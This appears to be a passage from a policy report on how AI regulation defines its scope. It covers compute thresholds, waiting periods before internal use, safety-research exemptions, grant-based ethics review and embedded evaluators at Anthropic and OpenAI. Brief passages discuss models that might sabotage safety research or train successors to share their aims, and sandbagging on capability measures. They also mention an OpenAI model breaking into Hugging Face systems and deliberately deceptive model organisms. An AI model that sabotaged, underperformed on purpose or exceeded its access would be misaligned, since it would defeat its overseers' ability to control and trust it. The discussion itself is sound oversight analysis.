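| When a reviewer can know it | Before training, as an estimate | During training at the earliest, and more reliably after post-training |
| Dangerous models it misses | Those that gain ability from better methods, other models' outputs or run-time compute | Those with abilities that nobody tested for, or that a small token budget hid |
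| Harmless models it catches | Large models with no dangerous ability | Models that pass only because the test is easier than reality |
| Cost | Little to calculate, more to verify | Little to run if automated, a great deal to build |
| Outside check | Cloud companies' records of chip use | Another tester can repeat the test |

Zero Energy complicates the usual argument that regulators need a compute filter because testing is expensive. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so twelve runs of one model would cost about $2,000 to $5,100. At the higher figure, a regulator could test 32 new models a year for about $165,000 in computing. Heim and Koessler estimate that a single training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million.

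The main costs come before the first run. AISI spent five months building the network, and the best models now solve it every time, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Tests of whether a model helps people in a laboratory need volunteers and supervision, so they will stay expensive even if computing gets much cheaper. But automated tests are cheap to run, so a regulator could set its compute filter well below 10^25 FLOP and test many more models, which would reduce the risk of missing a small, dangerous one.

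Compute is easy to calculate but harder for outsiders to verify. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. Software can recognise AI training from a computer cluster's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work. Chips that count their own operations securely would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide enough use.

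To settle the dispute, researchers need compute figures and test results for the same models. They could take a hundred models, many of them trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and record the compute used at each stage of training. They would then run the same tests of dangerous abilities on every model, with safeguards off and with several token budgets. For any compute threshold, the results would show how many dangerous models fall below it and how many harmless ones fall above it. Open-weight models are the obvious place to start, because anyone can test them and their developers often publish the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

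The order in which models pass each test would matter most. A compute filter gives regulators time to prepare if the first models to pass are nearly always above the compute threshold and smaller ones take years to follow. The filter is much less useful if some of the first models are below the threshold or if smaller ones follow within months.

The same study could measure how early testing gives a warning. Before each large run, the developer would write down which tests it expected the finished model to pass, and evaluators would test the checkpoints during training. After a dozen runs, they would know how often the forecasts were right and how far into training the first warning came.

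For the most capable models, only the companies can supply this information, and they have commercial reasons to withhold it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. A regulator that could demand compute records and test results, and keep them confidential, could do this kind of study without publishing such secrets.

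## Capability research outside large training runs

A lot of the work that makes AI more capable never produces a model that anyone would test. Matched compute records and test results for a hundred models would therefore show much less about where dangerous abilities came from than about which models have them.

Every scope rule has a unit of review, the thing the reviewer tests, approves or stops. Capability thresholds apply to models, and compute thresholds apply to models and the training runs that produce them. Pathogen rules apply to research projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover a company's activities as a whole, which would make its entire research programme the unit.

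Suppose the company with fifty thousand chips finishes its big run, then uses the same chips for another three months to run a thousand different experiments at once, each on fifty chips. The total is again about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but each experiment uses only 1.6 × 10^23, less than 2% of the EU's threshold for its strictest tier. None of the experiments would produce a model that counts as a frontier model anywhere, although the company might learn more from them than from the big run.

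### Experiments, internal use and AI researchers

Most of those experiments would be algorithmic, meaning they test changes to how a model learns. Researchers first try a change on a small model, where a failed test uses little compute, and repeat the test at a few larger sizes if it works. Changes that still work at those sizes go into the next large training run.

Developers seldom publish how they divide their chips between experiments and final runs. Kumar and Manning assumed that training released models takes 40% of AI compute, falling to 30%. These shares aren't measurements, but they suggest that a rule for released models applies to a minority of AI compute, and that this share is shrinking.

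Anthropic's recent delay shows why it matters whether oversight applies to training runs or to whole research programmes. The company moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research will continue. The research programme has slowed somewhat, because Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring and is moving more than a hundred others.

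Internal use is the other large omission. A model that no customer can reach may already be helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code volume is a poor measure of progress because an AI agent can write a lot of code that hardly matters. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is better evidence. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of that gain came from AI assisting researchers, with little from AI working alone.

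Capability research outside large training runs could change quickly. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers produce the biggest advances in AI. A company whose models matched them could run thousands of copies. A regulator could test such a model and find its safeguards adequate without learning anything about the research it was doing.

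### Proposals to cover the research itself

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz points out, they wanted the tools ready but didn't ask for a slowdown now. The letter was about a kind of research, while most existing rules apply to models.

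The following week, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the most detailed response, *How to pace the US frontier*. One of its options is to limit how a company divides its computing. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. The company with fifty thousand chips would then have at most 2,500 left for making its models more capable. The limit would be the same whether the company used those chips for one run or a thousand experiments, so the regulator would no longer have to decide which experiments were large enough to review.

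A company could get around such a limit by buying training data that a customer had generated with the company's own model. The proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures.

Another of the group's options is to let companies use AI in AI research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's November outline proposes a milder rule. A "significantly more capable" frontier model couldn't help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Safety work would be exempt. The aim is to give human researchers time to study the new model and to prevent a loop in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*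 (2026), a Japanese report from Mynavi News.

Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model and each time they begin to use one internally. According to Diario TI, the assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. This would close part of the gap around internal use, because companies could no longer wait until release to assess a model. Assessments would still be required only for models, so the thousand experiments would not need them. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

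### How much a waiting period would change

Anthropic is trying a shorter, voluntary wait of 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and, according to Diario TI, admits that the outline would legally require far more.

METR's trend gives a rough idea of how far behind each wait would put a developer. The time horizons below are for the older models it would have to use for research, assuming that horizons rose smoothly to today's 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months.

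| Minimum age of the model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 27 hours |
| 14 days | 25 hours |
| 60 days | 18 hours |
| 90 days | 15 hours |
| Nine months | 5 hours |

Real progress comes in jumps, and a wait matters more just after a large one, but the table still helps explain an initially surprising result. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures the waiting period alone wouldn't provide that much time.

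The estimate depends on a speculative model, and delay isn't the only purpose. Giving evaluators sixty days to examine an AI model before it helps develop its successor could be worthwhile even if this barely delayed development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the outline is a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further in rejecting regulation of individual models. According to Common Dreams, they argue that this case-by-case approach will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become.

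### What counts as much stronger

Anthropic's trial covers any model that advances the frontier, while the outline would cover only a much more capable one. A law would have to specify how much more capable the model must be, and compared with what.

If a law delays internal deployment of models that are much stronger than an earlier model, the choice of earlier model matters as much as the size of the margin. Suppose "much stronger" means ten points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a developer's last model scored 174 and its next three score 180, 186 and 192. If the law compares each model with the one before, every step is six points and none of the three has to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. If the model at 174 had completed a wait, the model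 at 186 would be twelve points ahead of it and would have to wait too. The proposal also sets a minimum level of ability, which exempts developers of weak models.

Pachocki's perplexity score could also serve as the measure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores are hard to compare between companies, which train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. That matters less for a waiting period, since the law would compare a developer's new model with its own earlier ones. A larger problem, which Kaplan raises, is that the score leaves out post-training. Mowshowitz observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. A waiting period based on perplexity might never have applied in that time.

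A general index has a weakness here too. The wait addresses the danger from a model's skill at AI research, and a model could improve a great deal at that while improving only a little on average. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure that focuses on AI research skills, but warns that companies might train their models to do badly on it. Auditors could check for this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

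The law must also specify when the waiting period starts, since developers keep training a model after it first becomes useful. Under annawang's proposal, the developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The proposal deliberately lets training continue during the wait, partly because developers would submit fewer versions for testing if doing so blocked further training.

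### What counts as safety work

The exemption makes sense because people who look for security holes or signs of deception should be able to use a new model if it is the best tool available. But the same work often makes models more capable.

Suppose researchers use the new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions halfway through long tasks. Fixing this makes the older model safer, because it now stops when told to, but also makes it a better programmer and research assistant. Or suppose they use the new model to write hard, automatically scored tests of hacking ability. A developer could use the same tests and scoring to train a model by reinforcement learning.

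The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. In its projection, it assumes that the 25% of compute reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute spent on them directly. In the example above, that would double the company's effective research effort from 2,500 chips to 5,000. Exempting safety research from oversight can therefore allow substantial capability progress even if every researcher is honest.

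A law that depends on what the researchers intended has all the difficulties of defining scope by purpose. The AI Futures Project prefers to require publication. A company that used its safety allowance for capability research would then have to fund all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. An auditor would only have to check that the work was public. However, companies might keep their real training code out of the experiments to protect it, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would begin with an allowance of about 5%, permit some redactions, and raise the allowance if the arrangement worked. Publication could also give a useful method to developers the rule doesn't cover, which would be worse than one company keeping the method secret.

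A narrower exemption could cover only listed tasks, such as testing the new model, monitoring other models and repairing security flaws. Work whose results are used to train the next model would have to wait. Compliance with this rule would be easier to audit than the intention behind the work, but the rule would delay some of the most valuable work, including better alignment training for that model.

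Another reason to prefer the narrow exemption is the fear that a model doing automated research might sabotage it or train its successor to share its own aims. Such a model could do the most harm in safety research, and a broad exemption would let it do that work first. Anthropic partly addresses this concern by allowing a model to do safety work only after approving it for internal use. Annawang's rule is stricter, because during the wait people may test the new model but may not use it to do research.

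Someone also has to check compliance. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge what counts as safety work, but doesn't say that anyone outside Anthropic checks the 14 days or logs which jobs use the model. Such a log would be simple to keep, and without one lawmakers can't learn much from the trial about whether safety work stays separate from other work.

### Safety studies that create harmful models

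Some safety research involves deliberately trying to make a model dangerous. To create a "model organism" for study, researchers might train a model to write secure code during tests and flawed code afterwards, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the behavior. Other researchers attack a safeguard to test whether it holds. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing hazardous biology from a model's training data makes the model more resistant to harmful retraining, and measuring that resistance requires attempting the retraining.

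Deliberately training a harmful trait into a model resembles the H5N1 ferret experiments fairly closely. In both cases researchers create the thing they fear in order to understand it, and the product might escape or the published method might help someone else make it. Containment has been a practical concern since the Hugging Face break-in. Review before the work begins would also be easier here than for most AI research, because the researchers know which harmful trait they want and can state it in a proposal instead of having to forecast it. A reviewer could ask whether a weaker model would answer the same question, who can copy the weights, whether the model can reach the internet, and when the researchers will delete it.

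The comparison with enhanced flu viruses fails in one important respect, because such a virus is dangerous in itself, while a tendency to lie is dangerous only in a model capable enough to act on it. A small model trained to write flawed code threatens only people who run that code. Criminals can also retrain open-weight models without approval, so delaying a university's study may protect nobody. And a review that applied only to deliberate harm would burden researchers who study dangerous behaviour but exempt product teams that produce the same behaviour by accident.

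Copying the 2026 pathogen policy would make this worse, because it bars federal funding for work that "seeks" a listed outcome, and researchers who build model organisms nearly always seek one. A better rule would require review, but not ban the work, when researchers add a harmful trait to a model that already has a dangerous ability, or deliberately give a model such an ability. That would cover an attempt to remove the safeguards from a model as good at hacking as Astra, but not most academic studies, which can use much weaker models.

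### Small models trained on biological data

A biological model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and it can propose new sequences. If a university group trained one with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the run would take 6 × (2 × 10^9) × 10^11, or 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual formula. Renting the chips would cost less than $1,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. Even the special limit for biological models in the since-revoked Executive Order 14110 was about eighty times higher than this run.

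The other triggers don't cover it either. The group has little or no revenue, the FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, and the 2026 pathogen policy generally excludes purely computational work. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about earlier American rules, which were based on agents and pathogens and so didn't cover a new protein design or synthetic sequence produced by an AI model.

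It is uncertain whether a model trained with so little compute could give real help with a weapon, and most biological models are used for medicine or basic science, so a lower compute limit is unattractive. It would have to be so low that it covered nearly every computational biology group, and it still wouldn't distinguish a model of plant enzymes from a model of human viruses.

Training data would be a better trigger for oversight. A group knows before it starts whether it plans to use data on how changes to a virus affect its spread, much as a laboratory knows whether it has anthrax. Sharma and colleagues propose several measures that could support such a rule. Applicants for grants in high-consequence research would complete a short self-assessment of how others might misuse the work. Journals could leave abstracts open but show detailed methods only to authenticated researchers, as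 some genomic databases already restrict access to their data. Developers could also remove hazardous papers from the training data for scientific language models.

These measures would work best for data that isn't yet public. Sharma and colleagues screened 52,713 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025 by searching titles and abstracts for terms from official lists. The search kept 2,361. An AI model then scored the 1,000 most recent and flagged 232 for at least one kind of sensitive content. This suggests that a good deal of sensitive material is already public, so a data rule would come too late for it, though a flag doesn't mean that the paper would help anyone build a weapon.

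### The burden on ordinary research

The most serious objection to overseeing this research is the number of projects that would need screening. Suppose universities start 20,000 machine-learning projects a year, deciding whether each is in scope takes half a day, and ten of them warrant oversight. Screening would then take 10,000 working days, or about 45 years of one person's work, to find ten projects that their own researchers may not recognise. A rule that made researchers wait for approval would take far more time. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce, since anyone can rent eight chips for a week and no inspector would know what they were for.

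Automated screening could reduce the number of papers people have to read. If the preprints that Sharma and colleagues didn't score resemble the ones they did, their method would flag about 550 out of 52,713, or 1%, few enough for people to read. But the AI model's scores varied between runs, and on all 17 criteria they fell short of the level of agreement that statisticians usually want for firm conclusions. A search based on known agents and techniques will also tend to miss new ones. A committee could therefore use screening to decide what to read first, but shouldn't rely on it to decide what is exempt.

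A more convincing reply is to review research programmes as a whole, and only at developers already in scope. A company that trains frontier models would report how it divides its computing, which models it uses for research and which new methods it has adopted. It wouldn't need permission for each experiment, and universities would have no new duties. Enforcement also becomes more plausible, because a large company has records of its computing jobs, many employees who could report a violation, and perhaps resident auditors. The AI Futures Project suggests that harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing, though it would prefer to have auditors too. The weak point is access, since Mowshowitz reports that companies which promised evaluators employee-like access are giving them less, partly to protect trade secrets.

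Programme review wouldn't cover a university lab that develops a new training method. It would apply when a frontier company tried the method on its own models. The company could then measure how much the method helped, and an auditor could ask what the company planned to do next. That is soon enough for most methods, because they do little harm until someone with a lot of chips uses them. It isn't soon enough for biological models, which need few chips, or for methods that make dangerous models cheap to train, because the people who use those methods may never come under review.

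## What funders, institutional boards and voluntary agreements can reach

Most of the rules so far would not cover university labs, but these labs apply for grants, and a funder can read a proposal before the experiment starts. Supporters of oversight through funding like that it comes early and needs no new law. Critics doubt that it can reach frontier AI at all, since a company with fifty thousand chips doesn't need a grant.

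Funders can attach conditions to their money and stop paying if a recipient breaks them. Anyone who dislikes the conditions can turn the money down, so they constrain only people who need the money.

### How far a grant can stretch

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on pathogen research extends this bargain well beyond the research the government funds. Its ban and review apply only to federally funded projects, but an institution that takes any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. The institution must also look for privately funded work that is or could become dangerous gain-of-function research, and report that work to its main federal funder every year.

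Suppose a university has a federal grant to study vaccines, and a private foundation pays another team there to alter a bird flu virus. The policy doesn't let the government forbid the second project, but the government will hear about it. If the university hides the project, it could lose the vaccine grant under the policy's five-year funding penalty. Each award must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, so a recipient that lies may also face a fraud claim.

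An institution that takes no federal money has none of these duties. The government strongly encourages it to adopt similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for future funding, but this matters only if it expects to apply. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take further statutory action. Even this unusually ambitious condition therefore gives officials only information about private research, and only at institutions that also take public money.

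An AI funder could copy the institution-wide duty. A university that accepted public AI money would then have to report certain kinds of AI projects even when a company paid for them, so a lab couldn't avoid reporting by changing sponsors. This would do little about frontier developers. A company with a $3 billion research budget and a $2 million federal grant would probably give up the grant rather than report on its other work. It would find terms in a large government contract harder to refuse, but it could still refuse them.

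### Frontier money and grant money

Private companies and their investors pay for nearly all frontier training. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That is about 450 times the $67 million of research covered by Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, a funding condition written for AI research, in its first five years. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, $67 million wouldn't quite rent the chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

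Investors are funders too, and could in principle insist on an outside review before each large training run. They have less reason to than a public funder, because a review might delay the product they are paying for, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the review, which they set up to fill the gap left by boards that protect human subjects. They wanted a requirement that applied to everyone, including researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion. Stanford researchers often sought funding, so the founders attached the review to two grant competitions at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), one for a few large projects and one for many small "seed" grants.

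HAI couldn't release money for a project in either competition until the review was complete. This scope rule was easy to apply because nobody had to decide beforehand whether a project was dangerous, used a lot of compute or counted as frontier AI. But it was over-inclusive, and Bernstein and colleagues estimate that an initial screening by staff could have spared the faculty panel about half the proposals.

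Applicants submitted a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society, groups within it and the rest of the world, and then explaining how their research design would reduce them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers also asked what would happen if other people built on the work or an outside company copied it, which is the right question to ask about the lab's training method.

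HAI judged scientific merit first and sent the panel only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5, though the researchers never saw the rating. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying projects. It cleared some proposals at once and asked other teams to respond, with its chairs as go-betweens. It then sent a recommendation to HAI, which made the final decision.

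The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six large and 35 small. All six large projects and ten of the small ones had to respond to the panel, three of them more than once. The panel eventually supported every project.

The panel's requests were mostly specific. It asked a team building AI tutors whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing with diverse groups. Another team wanted to sense stress at work, and feared that oppressive employers might use the technology. It had promised only to take privacy seriously. After a written exchange and a meeting, it agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper, a modest result given that risk.

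On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had missed. Harm to particular groups came up most often, on 11 projects, and deliberate misuse came up on eight. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns into 14 categories, none of which was the general advance of AI capabilities. A panel could easily add a question about capability advances, but it would need members who could answer it.

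Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if it were required, which supports making it compulsory. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. The most common complaint was too little guidance, including on how serious each problem was.

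This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen to apply because of the review. The survey also asked for opinions about the process, which can't establish whether the review prevented any harm.

Eleven interviewees thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but others, mainly engineers, were more hesitant. One researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority, because it faces no consequences if it clears a project that later hurts people. Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry about academic freedom by noting that researchers can still pursue their work with other funding. That is a fair reply, but researchers can also use other funding to avoid the review.

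### The review since its first year

Stanford HAI (2024) reported to the US National Science Foundation that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals. Bias was a risk in 80% of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

In one of those projects, which raised concerns close to those of pathogen policy, a team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel pressed them to do more. They consulted federal officials, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The panel began to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. A compute threshold or a developer-size test would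 almost certainly have missed this project.

The review is still in force. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call requires a one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for selection. The institute expects to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000. A team that spent all of a full grant left after the university's charge on renting chips could afford about 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's lowest threshold.

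The idea has also spread somewhat. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel receives ad hoc requests from researchers outside the grant process, and according to Stanford (2023), several major technology companies were using the review as a model. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie a review to some other resource its researchers need, such as new staff. For an AI developer, the obvious resource is chips. An internal board that could withhold chips until a review was complete would be able to oversee the small experiments that no law covers. But the board would work for the company it was supposed to restrain, and the company could overrule or dissolve it.

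### What larger funders ask

National funders have more money than a university institute, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) found that funders such as the NSF and UK Research and Innovation mostly asked about benefits to society, which gave applicants little incentive to mention harms. Stanford HAI proposes that the NSF ask about possible harms in the same part of the application and add a reviewer or two who can judge the answers. This would extend the Stanford approach to universities across the country without a separate panel at each one.

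The EU's research programmes have a more developed procedure. Under Horizon 2020, which ran until 2020, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and every proposal in line for funding had an ethics review, whatever the applicant had declared. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes the steps. At the European Research Council, staff decided whether proposals that raised no immediate issue needed a full screening. In the EU's main fellowship programme, most proposals in line for funding went straight to screening by at least two outside experts. Serious cases then got a deeper assessment. Reviewing every proposal in line for funding is stricter than the American pathogen policy's random audits, which cover at most a quarter of researchers' "no" answers.

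Horizon Europe, the successor programme, added artificial intelligence to the checklist. Applicants have to declare whether their project develops, deploys or uses it. So many scientists now use AI in ordinary work that this trigger is extremely broad, and the people who read the explanations have to do nearly all the sorting.

### Where a refusal matters

A funder has the most influence when the applicant can't get the same support elsewhere. A condition on a single small experiment is weak. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chips for the lab's one-week run would cost about $1,400, which a professor could find in almost any budget. But the lab also needs to pay students and staff for years, so a condition that covers everything it does while it holds the grant is much harder to avoid.

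Public computing programmes may be the funders best placed to oversee research. An academic who wanted to use 10^24 FLOP would need about $700,000 to rent the chips, and few have that much. A programme that lends out chips learns in advance how much computing each applicant wants, can refuse the request, and can keep records of what people run. An ordinary grant-maker sees only the plan and the final report.

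Funders of safety research could also ask for a containment plan before paying for a study that deliberately makes a model misbehave, if the model is powerful enough to do damage. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't affect the same experiment inside a company.

None of these funders has leverage over the company with fifty thousand chips. Without a statute, an overseer can get access only if the company agrees.

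### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
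- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

As written, this covers a lot. The controls apply during training as well as after release, and companies should ensure that their models don't break into technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

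But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. No agency decides which models count as frontier models, so in practice each signatory decides for itself. Developers that didn't sign have made no commitment under it. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

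The accord does have the advantage of speed. The companies signed it about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, while the FRONTIER Act was still pending in December. It may also have had some effect, since OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it brought in outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the company's chief executive had promised embedded evaluators before the signing, so the accord can't be the only reason for the assessors.

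### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, on terms agreed with it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

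| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
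| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after post-training | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish |

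These agreements cover work that most laws don't. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developer's control during internal use, and it can query checkpoints from unfinished training runs. METR's broad access at Anthropic is the closest so far to a review of a whole research programme, although it excludes model architecture and therefore some of the capability research.

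OpenAI can narrow Apollo's safety assessment at almost every stage. It chooses the evaluator. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that it agreed not to hide data merely for being unfavourable. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

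The terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* require Apollo to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with staff who aren't on an approved list. This may discourage, for example, an engineer who wants to tell Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

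Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. But only some evaluators get these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz seems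 right that the partners are credible and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

Lack of time can limit a review as much as lack of permission. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers got six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Transluce has six weeks, but its remit is much smaller.

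METR's partial remedy was to publish its own proposals in October, before OpenAI announced its terms. Outsiders could then compare the two, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. An evaluator can also refuse a bad agreement, but the company may then find a more accommodating evaluator.

Evaluators find it harder to refuse a company that pays them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Evaluators would then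 no longer rely on the company for income, but they would still need its permission for access.

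## Who settles borderline cases and who can move the line

Under the White House Accord, each company decides which of its models count as frontier models. The signatories will also meet regularly to set their own standards, according to Business Standard. A statute can instead name others who decide unclear cases and who may change a trigger that is out of date.

An invented start-up called Hazel can serve as a test case. Over three years it has earned $8 million and spent $40 million on AI. It trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $4 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price, and sells access in Europe and America. Tests before release show nothing alarming. Four months later, an outside tester gives the model better tools and far more tokens, and the model breaks into a hardened test network without human help. Its training compute is below the EU's threshold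 of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest tier and far below the American threshold of 10^26.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The AI Act leaves the first decision to the developer. Most developers will only check whether they have passed 10^25 FLOP, but the duty to notify the European Commission depends on the model's capabilities. Hazel would therefore have to notify the Commission if its model matched the most advanced ones. Hazel could reasonably conclude that a model that is very good at hacking but ordinary at everything else doesn't match them.

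The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer that objects to show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated, so any remaining doubt counts against the developer.

If Hazel didn't notify, the Commission could still designate its model under the Annex XIII criteria. A designated developer can't challenge its status as quickly as one that notified, because it must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. It must also give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

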